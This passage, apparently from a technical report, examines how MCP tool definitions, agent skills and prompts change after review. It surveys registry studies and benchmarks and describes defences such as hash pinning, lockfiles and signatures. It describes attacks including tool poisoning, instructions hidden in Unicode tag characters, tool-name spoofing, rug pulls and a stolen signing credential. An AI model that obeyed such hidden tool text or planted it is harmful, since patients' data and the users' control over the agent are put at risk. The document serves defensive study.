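It is only an estimate, because the time-to-live is a hint. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page, a server may change its tools before the time runs out, and a client may keep using an expired copy if it can't reach the server. Suppose the clinic's client fetches the list at 10:00 with a time-to-live of five minutes, and the messaging company edits the description at 10:01. If the client hasn't subscribed to notices, the clinic's agent may use the old description until 10:05, while another customer's agent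 that connects at 10:02 gets the new one. If a text message goes wrong at 10:03, the company's records of its edits won't show which description the clinic's agent had read.

Some servers will not provide a useful cache lifetime. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* page for Python developers gives the default as zero, which makes the copy out of date immediately. McCaffrey also warns that a careless or malicious server could set a very long one, though clients may ignore it.

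The new version recommends that servers return their tools in the same order each time. This saves money by keeping the start of the prompt the same. It also makes lists easier to compare, because reordering the tools would change a hash of the whole list even if every definition stayed the same. Since servers may not follow the recommendation, an auditor should still sort the tools by name before comparing two lists.

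Another change is an optional extension called MCP Apps, which lets a server supply a small interactive page, such as a form for choosing an appointment, that the application displays in the conversation. Each tool declares its page template ahead of time. The Model Context Protocol project explains in its account of the release candidate that applications can then fetch the template and review its security before anything runs. When a user presses a button on the page, the action goes through the same consent and audit steps as a direct tool call.

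Declaring a page's template early is the closest the specification comes to prior review. This covers the page but not the tool's description, and it applies only if both the application and the server support the extension. The server can also declare a different template later.

The release also gives auditors better evidence after an action. A server may now ask the user a question only while handling a client request, so an auditor can trace each question to the request behind it. Servers that used to track a task through a hidden session must now give the model an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model returns with each later call. The identifier therefore appears in the saved context, although the basket's contents remain on the server. The specification also standardizes the names of the labels that developers use to follow a request through several systems. If the clinic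 and the messaging company both log these labels, an auditor can match a tool call in one log with its effects in the other.

### What the specification doesn't guarantee

The standard fields of a tool definition don't include a version number or a date. A `tools/list` request returns only the current list, so an auditor can recover an old definition only if somebody saved it. The specification recommends that clients log tool use for auditing, but a log of calls may not include the definitions that were in the model's context at the time.

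Even a saved tool list may not match what the server offered at any single moment. A server with many tools can return them in several pages, each with its own time-to-live, and the specification doesn't guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the server changes between the first page and the second, the client may get the same tool twice or miss one. A client that needs a consistent copy should fetch every page again from the beginning.

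A tool's name should be unique on its own server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and self-assigned server names may not be unique either. If a log entry records only the tool's name, an auditor might not be able to tell which company received the data.

Most importantly, a server can change what a tool does without changing its definition. For example, the messaging company could begin storing every text it sends without editing the tool's description.

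Many agents and servers will also keep using older versions of the protocol for some time. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support for the new version was still rolling out across the company's products.

### How often servers change

Three studies from 2026 measured change in MCP servers: Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server*, Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, and the part of Liu and colleagues' *MCPEvol-Bench* that covers real servers. Their results are hard to compare because each study observed different text.

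| Study | What it observed | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Descriptions, package names and server addresses in the public registry | September 2025 to August 2026 | 51.1% of servers with more than one version changed |
| Bharti | Whole registry entries, and the short descriptions in them | April 30 to July 28, 2026 | 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days |
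| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions in successive published versions of 515 servers | Each server's first version to its latest | 54.6% of the initial tools had been modified or removed |

The registry is a public directory of MCP servers. An entry gives a server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, and where to download or reach it. Kraishan checked all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. If the messaging company rewrote the description of `send_text`, neither registry study would detect the change.

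### Kraishan's census

In August 2026 Kraishan copied the entire registry, which then held 21,643 servers. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version, and Kraishan compared each version with the next. The comparison showed that 51.1% of the 8,900 had changed their description, packages or address at least once, and 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent.

"Silent" here means that a server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a description counts. Descriptions had changed at 36.4% of the servers, which suggests that rewording accounts for much of the total.

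More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name in the registry but moved to a different host. If the clinic's messaging server did this, patients' phone numbers and messages would go to another machine, possibly one under someone else's control. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, such as a switch to a new hosting company. But neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. Kraishan recommends that clients ask for consent again when the host changes, and that the registry store a version history of tool definitions.

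The changes also tended to come early. Among servers that changed at all, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but that would be true only for someone who installed one of these servers on the day it was first published. A clinic that installs a server six months after its release does so well after this early period of changes.

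Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. The changes probably didn't cause the weaknesses. Kraishan's simplest explanation is that developers who work without much process tend to produce both. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed only 56% of them.

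### Bharti's 89-day panel

Bharti, an independent researcher, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, while it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. On average, 11.9% of the entries present on a given day changed in some way within the next 30 days, and the figure ranged from 11.4% to 12.3% across three separate 30-day periods. Only 3.3% of the short descriptions changed in 30 days.

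These figures look much lower than Kraishan's, partly because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes the 12,743 servers that had published only one version and so could not have changed. The servers that changed in Kraishan's census make up 21% of the whole registry. Over Bharti's 89 days, about 25% of the servers with enough observations changed at least once. The two studies agree fairly well, given that Bharti counted a change to any part of an entry and Kraishan counted changes to only three parts.

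Most servers in the panel were stable, and a few changed constantly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. This makes it easy to overestimate how fast a review goes out of date. On a typical day, about 1.47% of the entries changed. If each day's changes fell on a fresh random selection of servers, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 0.358$$

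or 35.8%, three times what Bharti measured. The real figure is lower because many of the changes came from the same servers again and again.

Bharti ranked servers by their past changes to test whether an auditor with limited time could catch later changes by rechecking the servers that had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. The share drops to about 10% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are included.

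Past changes help predict future ones. A server whose description had changed in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only about 5% of servers had changed their description by the time of the first ranking, so an auditor soon runs out of servers with a history of changes. About half of the later changes came from new servers, which have no history and change more often than established ones.

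Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description and rechecking the description as soon as its hash changes, which would have required about 39 checks a day across the registry. Bharti also recommends a regular sweep of the whole registry to cover new servers and anything missed. A weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630.

An auditor must also check that the text under review is current. Bharti, who runs a commercial scanner, found that 747 of its 18,543 live assessments (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. About half of these had been out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Outsiders can't check these figures because Bharti hasn't released the scanner's records, but the data behind the other results is public.

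A server can also disappear from the registry and come back, which could matter to a company that approves servers by name. Bharti recorded 778 such returns. In 43 of them the entry had changed, including the description in 12 cases. The other 735 came back identical, so most of the disappearances were probably technical faults. Bharti couldn't check whether any of the names had a new owner.

### The chance of a change among ten servers

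Suppose the clinic connects its agent to ten outside servers and reviews all ten registry entries on the first of the month. With Bharti's figure, each entry has an 88.1% chance of staying the same for 30 days. The chance that at least one changes is

$$1 - 0.881^{10} \approx 0.72$$

or 72%. With the low and high figures from Bharti's three periods, it would be 70% or 73%. For the short descriptions alone, the chance is about 29%.

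This calculation assumes that the clinic picks its servers at random from the registry, that the servers change independently of each other, and that the coming month resembles the spring and summer of 2026. At least the first assumption would not hold for a real clinic, which would probably choose established servers, and these change less often than new ones. Bharti followed one group of servers from their arrival and found that their rate of change fell by about two-thirds over ten weeks.

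The assumption that servers change independently is also doubtful, because one publisher may update all of its servers on the same day. The ten busiest publishers accounted for 17.7% of all changes. In the extreme case where all ten of the clinic's servers came from one publisher that always updated them together, the chance of any change would be only 11.9%.

The 72% also refers to registry entries, which can change when only a version number is new and can stay the same when a tool changes. The calculation is a reason for the clinic to check more than once, but it does not estimate the probability that its agent will read different text.

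### Changes in the tools themselves

Liu and colleagues studied something closer to what the model reads. They downloaded the published versions of MCP servers from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and ran them to see which tools they offered. After removing packages that wouldn't run, they had 515 servers with 9,273 versions. Of the tools in the servers' first versions, developers had modified 32.5% and removed 22.1% by the latest versions.

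In these packages, the most common changes were rewording a tool's description and adding a new tool. On remote servers, developers more often changed a tool's inputs, for instance by rewording an input's description or adding an optional input. Liu and colleagues suggest that operators of these servers avoid larger changes because they don't want to interrupt their service. The number of tools, the number of inputs and the length of the descriptions tended to grow over time, so later reviewers usually have more to read.

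The 54.6% total can't be converted into a monthly rate, because the time between a server's first and latest versions varies. The sample also leaves out packages that no longer ran. If those were mostly abandoned projects that had stopped changing, the figure overstates how much servers in general change.

These definitions also come from published packages. The clinic could run one version of such a package for a year and avoid every later change to its definitions. It can't do this with the messaging company's server, where an edit reaches all customers as soon as their clients fetch the list again. None of the three studies tracked, day by day and across the whole registry, the definitions that remote servers like this one return.

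Remote servers can also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them weekly and found that the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. An auditor who investigates an incident three months later may therefore find that the server no longer returns any definitions.

*ProbeID* (2026) presents a method for checking a tool's identity by observing what the tool does. The researchers called 59 read-only tools, called them again 24 hours later, and compared the results, allowing for each tool's usual variation. Four tools had changed, but three of them belonged to a weather server, whose results should change from day to day. The researchers also had to reinstall four servers during the test, and three more tools behaved differently afterward, even though the servers' version numbers were the same. Reinstalling a package can bring in newer versions of other packages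 it depends on, so recording a server's version number is not always enough to reproduce what its tools did.

### Ordinary maintenance

Most of these changes are routine software maintenance, such as correcting descriptions, adding options, removing tools that nobody needs and moving to cheaper hosts. Kraishan scanned the tool descriptions in the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as tool poisoning, and found none. The scanner could recognize only openly worded instructions, so it may have missed disguised ones, but the well-known form of the attack must be very rare in the registry.

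A reviewer who treats every change as a possible attack will therefore raise many false alarms. But a change made for a harmless purpose can still cause harm when a particular agent reads it. The messaging company's sentence about the reason for the appointment would pass any scan for malicious text. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know that the agent works for a clinic and has access to patients' records.

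## How much run-time loading improves performance

The clinic could avoid most surprises from outside text by keeping all of its agent's standing text fixed, but the decision depends on what the agent would lose. Developers load text at run time for four main reasons: to give the agent current facts, to save room in the context, to offer more tools than a prompt can hold, and to let the agent learn from past tasks.

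Most experiments on these benefits vary when the agent reads a text, not whether someone can edit it after a review. The clinic could freeze its policy folder with each release and still have the agent open one policy at a time. A reviewer could then read every file beforehand, and the agent would still save room in its context.

### Current facts

A frozen text can't contain a fact that changed after its release. If the clinic issues a release every 30 days and a rule changes at a random moment, the agent works from the old rule for 15 days on average. With 20 rule changes a month, about ten rules will be out of date at any time. Searching the live folder cuts the delay to the time it takes to rebuild the index, which might be one night.

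This gain depends only on the dates, whichever model the clinic uses. The clinic can get most of it by releasing its policy text more often. With daily releases, the delay averages half a day, and a reviewer reads less than one changed rule per day on average. Daily releases would still be too slow for free appointment slots, which change by the minute, so the agent has to look those up with a tool.

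### Room in the context

*Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) compared different ways of giving agents the same skills. In one version, the whole skill was in the context from the start. In another, the agent started with a short core and a list of the other sections, and used a tool to request the ones it wanted. The main runs used GPT-5.5 through GitHub Copilot.

| Benchmark | Length of the skill (tokens) | Success with the whole skill | Success with sections on request | Change in input tokens |
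|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (answering questions from search results) | 2,000 | 84.1% | 84.1% | +48.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 8,100 | 80.0% | 81.1% | −35.6% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 1,100 | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | −12.6% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 6,100 | 57 of 84 | 62 of 84 | −62.5% |
| SynthProc (artificial procedures) | 9,700 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | −73.0% |

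For the last three benchmarks, Nakasuji counted text that the provider could reuse from an earlier call as a tenth of its actual length. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the methods are equally good.

The savings varied much more. A ScienceWorld task usually needed only one of the skill's 16 procedures, so the agent saved a lot by leaving out the other 15. In ALFWorld the procedures were short and the agent needed them all the time, and most of the saving disappeared once Nakasuji counted the agent's longer outputs. In SearchQA the instructions led the agent to load sections before answering, and it ended up reading more than if it had loaded the whole skill.

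In simplified form, Nakasuji's estimate of the input tokens that on-demand loading saves is

$$\text{tokens saved} \approx A - (r-1)B - rL, \qquad A = \sum_i s_i(1 - p_i)$$

$s_i$ is the length of optional section $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the agent opens it, so $A$ is the text the agent avoids reading. The other two terms are the extra text the agent processes when it asks for sections. In these terms, $r$ is the number of model calls, $B$ is the text that every call includes (the harness's own text, the skill's core and the task), and $L$ is the definition of the loading tool.

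Suppose a clinic skill has ten optional sections of 800 tokens each, and the agent opens one per request, avoiding 7,200 tokens. If $B$ is 3,000 tokens, $L$ is 300 and loading takes two calls, run-time loading adds 3,600 tokens, so the net saving is 3,600. If the skill had only two such sections and the agent opened one, run-time loading would avoid 800 tokens but still add 3,600, so loading the whole skill would use fewer tokens.

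Loading a whole library can also make an agent less accurate. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, hid a random code in each skill and asked a model to return the code from the skill that matched a request. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

| Skills in the library | All texts in the context | One text on demand |
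|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 42% | 96% |
| 50 | 13% | 72% |
| 100 | 0% (the texts didn't fit) | 100% |

At 50 skills, the full texts filled less than half of the model's context window, so the model was confusing skills well before it ran out of room. The rise from 72% to 100% in the last column suggests that the particular skills in the library mattered as well as their number. The smaller Qwen3-8B was an exception at 20 skills, where it did better when it had all the texts, at 68% compared with 38%. The test measured only whether small models could pick the right skill, not whether they could then use it to do a job.

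A larger model gained less accuracy from on-demand loading. In *The Router Within* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose among 20 skills after reading either their full texts or only their names and descriptions. On three of four tests, the two scores differed by 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. On the fourth, the model scored 0.64 with the full texts and 0.56 with the short descriptions. The full texts lengthened the median prompt from 1,300 tokens to between 28,000 and 52,000, so the main benefit of the short descriptions was shorter prompts.

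### More tools than a prompt can hold

At PayPal, tool definitions once took up 140,200 tokens at the start of every session, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window. According to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), the company then gave its agents a tool for searching the catalog, which cut the starting total to 1,300 tokens. A search took 0.57 seconds on average. Bui reports a similar problem in OpenDev, where outside tool definitions had used up to 40% of the context before the user's first message.

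Many coding agents now leave tool definitions out of the context until the model searches for them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven systems, found that Codex does this by default for tools from MCP servers, while Hermes does it only if the definitions would take up more than 10% of the context window. Claude Code also does it by default, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it loads every definition at the start with older models and in its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

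These figures measure space in the context, not how many tasks the agents completed. *Dynamic ReAct* (2025) concludes that searching for tools is more accurate than loading them all, but its headline 50% improvement comes from indexing the tools with more context. Workday's results suggest that a crowded prompt can lower accuracy, though Workday tested small models with skills rather than tool definitions.

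A large enough tool catalog can't be loaded in full. If PayPal's catalog doubled, its definitions alone would overflow a 200,000-token window. The clinic's six tools take up only 1,200 tokens at 200 tokens each, Bui's estimate for a typical definition, so the clinic has almost nothing to gain from tool search.

Tool search doesn't require live definitions either. An agent can search a fixed catalog that a reviewer has read. As with skills, though, the reviewer can't tell which entries the agent will load.

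### Skills that the agent has to find

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help when people choose them for the task. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, in fields ranging from natural science to finance. With these curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

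Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics. The paper attributes this difference to how much the models had already learned in training. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. On 13 tasks the agents did worse with skills, sometimes because the skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed.

People wrote these skills before the tests, so a reviewer could have read them all. The improvement came from the skills' content, which a fixed design can also include.

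*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the same tasks to test how much of this gain remains when an agent has to find its own skills in a collection of 34,198 public ones. The table gives pass rates.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
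| Curated skills, which it could open or ignore | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A search of the collection, with the curated skills added | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| A search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The agent has the same skills in the first two rows, so comparing them directly tests the effect of letting the model choose which skills to load. Claude's score fell by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 9.6, while Kimi's barely changed. Claude opened all the curated skills in only 49% of runs. When it had to search for them, its gain was less than a quarter of the 20 points it gained from loading them all. When there were no curated skills to find, the two weaker models scored slightly lower than with no skills at all, perhaps because they spent effort on irrelevant instructions.

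Liu, Ji and colleagues also object that the curated skills fit their tasks too closely. One task is to identify days of flooding at river stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days. Li, Liu and colleagues rejected skills that contained a task's answer, but a skill can leave out the answer and still describe nearly every step. The average gain of 16.6 points they measured therefore probably overstates what a general-purpose skill would add.

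### Learning from past tasks

SkillsBench also tested agents that wrote skills for themselves before attempting each task. Their pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5, and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills had raised pass rates for the same three combinations by 18 to 25 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confident but wrong advice.

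*FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, had a similar result when agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns. In both tests, the agents wrote their skills without experience of similar tasks. Agents might do better if they corrected their skills over many tasks, but neither benchmark tested this.

The memory experiments described earlier do cover longer periods, and memory helped some models and hurt others. The clinic therefore can't assume that its agent will improve with use. It would have to test the agent on the clinic's own tasks, with and without memory.

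The gains from skills and memory may partly overlap, but few tests vary both. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test combinations of the two with four harnesses and 11 models. The design came out in November 2026, before the runs were complete. It has only four research tasks so far, too few to settle the question for other kinds of work.

### Agents on servers that have changed

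A live tool definition keeps the agent's information current, but the agent still has to use the new version well. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this in MCPEvol-Bench with 12 models, 201 tasks and 123 MCP servers. They ran each task on the original servers, and again after a language model had made three and then five rounds of edits to the servers. Another model scored how fully the agent had completed each task, from 1 to 10.

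| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The agents received the new definitions, including current descriptions and input schemas, at the start of each run. Across the three strongest models, planning mistakes and misreadings of tool results each rose by about 35%, while the agents chose the wrong tool or sent malformed calls about as often as before. Llama had failed most of the work from the start, so its stable score doesn't show that it adapted well.

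Something about the new versions must have made the tasks harder. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe the edits as disrupting established workflows, but each run began with an empty history, so the agents had no established workflows. Adding a tool lowered the score by an estimated 0.96 points and rewording a tool's description by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. These estimates are rough because a server often had several edits, and the researchers divided the effect equally among them.

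Part of the decline may also come from the choice of tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that looked solvable with the original servers, then checked them by running agents on those servers, which put any other version at a disadvantage. In a second test, on real versions of 50 servers, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on older versions than on current ones. This supports the explanation, although older versions may also have lacked useful features.

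MCPEvol-Bench didn't test agents with frozen definitions. How they would do depends on the change, as the clinic's messaging tool illustrates.

| What the messaging company does | Agent with the live definition | Agent with a frozen definition |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an optional input | May use the input well or badly | Works as before |
| Rewords the description | May write different messages | Works as before |
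| Requires a country code | Can supply the code | Has every message rejected |
| Replaces the tool with one under a new name | Can call the new tool | Has every message rejected |

A frozen definition can therefore fail completely, but the failure is easy to notice because the server returns an error. If a reworded description leads the agent to include medical details in its text messages, every call still succeeds, so the clinic may learn of the problem only from a patient.

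Developers can recover some of the lost performance. On the most heavily edited servers, adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. A planning module, which doesn't need text from earlier sessions, raised the score to 6.52. Because the researchers added these modules only on the edited servers, the gains may reflect better general performance rather than better adaptation.

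### How wording alone changes the choice of tool

The model can't see a tool's code when it decides which tool to call. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, express the choice as

$$t^* = \arg\max_i \; P(t_i \mid q, \text{name}_i, \text{desc}_i, \text{schema}_i)$$

where $q$ is the user's request and $t^*$ is the tool that the model considers most likely to fit. If two tools do exactly the same thing, only their names, descriptions and input schemas can separate them.

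Wang, Li and colleagues measured the effect by changing the descriptions of tools but not the tools themselves. Stating clearly what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect on selection, at 11.6%, followed by describing the tool accurately, at 8.8%. When servers with the same functions competed, one whose descriptions met the team's quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%, an equal share among five servers.

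Better descriptions usually help the user because they let the model find the right tool. But because descriptions influence which tool the model chooses, a company has a reason to rewrite its own even if its service hasn't improved. Suppose the clinic connected two messaging companies so that one could replace the other during an outage. If the second company improved its description, the agent might start sending it most of the patients' phone numbers and messages. Freezing the definitions would prevent either company from shifting the choice this way. The clinic could also have its harness, rather than the model, choose the company.

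### Where a fixed text performs as well

A fixed text can match run-time loading when the developers know the agent's work in advance. On the spreadsheet tasks, Nakasuji also tried a version of the skill with six sections permanently removed. This version used 55.5% fewer input tokens than the whole skill, the largest saving of any version, and succeeded in 81.1% of cases, as often as the best on-demand method. A reviewer could read the shortened skill once and know that the agent would have all of it on every call. But Nakasuji had reused the test cases during development, and the shortened skill might fail on spreadsheets that need one of the missing sections.

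In other cases, the instructions make little difference, however the agent receives them. Many software projects include a file of instructions for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no such text, agents given the whole file in every prompt, and agents that could open a set of project notes on demand.

| Agent | No text | Always in the prompt | Read on demand |
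|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment had so few tasks that it could easily have missed a real difference. Khatri calculated that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The notes were also much longer than the instruction file in two of the three projects. Khatri examined runs that had nearly succeeded and found engineering mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

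A larger study also found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 tasks. Instruction files written by a model slightly lowered the success rate, and files from the projects' own developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised it by 2.4%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the files increased costs by about 20%. The agents followed the instructions, which often led them to test and explore more.

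Such files can also save time, which success rates don't measure. One file in Khatri's study included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. These figures come from only five tasks, but an agent can't easily work out facts like the suite's running time by reading code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project doesn't document elsewhere. A short file of this kind is also easy to review.

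The clinic's confirmation rule is such a requirement. The agent can't infer it, and it applies to every cancellation, so the clinic should keep it in the system prompt. The agent's six tools and booking instructions are also short and in constant use. Keeping them fixed would reduce performance little or not at all, unless the messaging company makes an incompatible change.

### Where a fixed text can't do the task

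The policy folder is too large to handle the same way. At 400 tokens per document, the clinic's 1,000 documents would total 400,000 tokens, twice the context window in PayPal's example. Even if a longer window could hold them, sending them all on every call would be expensive. The clinic can freeze the files between releases, but the agent still has to search them.

A fixed text also can't cover tasks that its developers didn't foresee. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming and system administration tasks, comes with no skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues had agents search their public collection for skills to use. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of the tasks without skills and 61.4% with the ones it found. It passed 65.5% when it first explored the task and then rewrote those skills to suit the task.

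That gain of 7.8 points came with instructions that are much harder to review in advance, because the agent writes the final version after it has seen the task. The agent also tried the task before its scored attempt, which may account for part of the gain. A general-purpose assistant may need to write its own instructions this way. But most patients who contact a clinic want to book, move or cancel a visit, so the clinic can write those instructions itself and have the agent pass unusual requests to the staff.

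## Pinning approved text and asking again when it changes

The messaging company can rewrite its tool definition at any time, and MCP doesn't require the clinic's agent to get approval before using the new text. The clinic can add that requirement by pinning the definition. Its harness records a fingerprint of the version a developer approved, checks each later version against it, and refuses or flags any that differ.

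### How pinning works

1. The harness fetches the definition, and a developer reads and approves it.
2. The harness rewrites the definition in a standard form and computes a hash of the result.
3. It stores the hash, the approved text, the date and the server's address.
4. Whenever it loads the tool list again, it repeats the rewriting and hashing and compares the new hash with the stored one.
5. If the two match, the model receives the definition. If they differ, the harness blocks the tool, records a warning or asks a developer to approve the new text.

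The fingerprint can be written as

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(C(D))$$

where $D$ is the definition, $C$ puts it in the standard form, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Tool definitions are written in JSON, a data format in which a server can put the name before or after the description, or change the spacing, without changing the meaning. These changes do alter the hash, so converting each definition to a standard form before hashing it prevents false alarms. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a standard form that fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. It does not reorder lists, so the hash still changes if a server lists the required inputs in a new order.

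The hash changes only when a field it covers changes. mcpseal, a free program for pinning MCP tools, hashes each tool's name, description and input schema. A July 2026 release of Vercel's software kit for agents added functions that cover the description, input schema and title. Neither list includes annotations such as the read-only label, so a server could change that label without causing a mismatch.

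The harness should also store which server each tool came from. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) warns that a malicious server could offer a tool named `read_file` and receive calls meant for the harness's own tool of that name. The attack in the paper's title hides instructions in Unicode tag characters, which most programs don't display, so a developer would not see them on an approval screen but the model would receive them. The hash changes if a server adds such characters after approval, but a developer would unknowingly approve any that were there from the start, so the screen should reveal hidden characters.

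When the hashes differ, mcpseal blocks the tool and shows the old and new descriptions, while Vercel lets the application's developer decide what to do. If the clinic's harness blocks the messaging tool, no patient gets a reminder until somebody approves the change. If it only records a warning, the reminders continue, but the agent follows text that nobody at the clinic has read.

The clinic could also keep giving the model the old definition. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* describes a program that copies definitions from a server into the application's code, so the text changes only with a new release of the application. But the agent's calls will fail if the server starts to require something the old definition doesn't include.

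### Lockfiles for skills and prompts

Programmers already use lockfiles to pin the packages their software depends on. A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of each package. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the idea to skills. Its example lockfile records a hash for each of three skills. It also records a hash of the whole list to reveal later edits, though anyone who can edit the list can also recompute that hash.

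*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) does the same for prompts and agent definitions. Its installer stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash, and it stamps the lockfile with a secret key. By default, the program derives this key from the lockfile's location, so any other program under the same user account can forge the stamp. The stamp catches accidental changes, such as a bad merge, but not a deliberate attack. An agent that can run commands might be able to rewrite its own lockfile, so the clinic should keep the approved hashes where the agent can't write.

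A user can pin a skill on GitHub to a tag or a commit, and the update command then skips it. A tag is weaker than a commit because an author can normally move it to a different commit. GitHub also lets authors publish immutable releases, which even the repository's administrators can't alter, so an attacker who takes over the repository can't change a release that people have already pinned.

Pinning a skill doesn't pin anything the skill fetches. For example, the hash of Vercel's skill for checking web pages stays the same when the guidelines it downloads change. The clinic's policy folder has a related problem, because staff edit it every week. The clinic could have one person approve each edited document and let the search index accept only documents that match a list of approved hashes, but corrections would then have to wait for that person's approval.

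A hash shows that a skill has changed, but *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) points out that it doesn't show which part changed or by how much. Fuzzy hashes, which are meant to give similar files similar fingerprints, don't solve this. In that paper's tests, one kind scored between 0.53 and 0.63 at recognizing rewritten skills, while guessing would score 0.5. A simpler remedy is to hash each file separately and keep the approved text, so a reviewer can compare the versions line by line.

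### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a skill with a private key that only the publisher should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the files came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signatures that cover a skill's whole folder, including its scripts. Under the strict setting, the check fails even if someone has only added a file.

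NVIDIA warns users that a signature doesn't prove a skill is safe, since a publisher can sign a harmful skill just as easily. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares trusting a skill because of its signature to assuming that a signed program contains no malware. In *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, NVIDIA signs a skill only after scanning it for risky content and having agents do test tasks with and without it. The company runs these tasks because a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent perform worse.

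Attackers can also get a valid signature by breaking into the publisher's release process. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for recording how software was built, this happened to TanStack, a publisher of JavaScript packages, on May 11, 2026. The attackers placed code in storage that TanStack's release process shared with less trusted processes. During a release, this code stole the signing credential and published 84 malicious package files, whose signed records named the correct repository and release process. A user who checked for the expected publisher would have accepted them. SLSA notes that the release runs had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack quickly.

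A lockfile accepts only versions that somebody has already approved, so a project pinned to an earlier TanStack version would have stayed on it until someone chose to update.

*ETDI* (2025) combines signatures with pinning for MCP tools. Servers sign each version of a tool's definition, and the client asks for approval again when the version changes. The proposal responds to "rug pulls", in which a provider alters a tool after users have approved it. In the paper's example, a wallpaper program starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them, but its version number stays at 1.0. A client therefore has to compare the contents as well as the version number.

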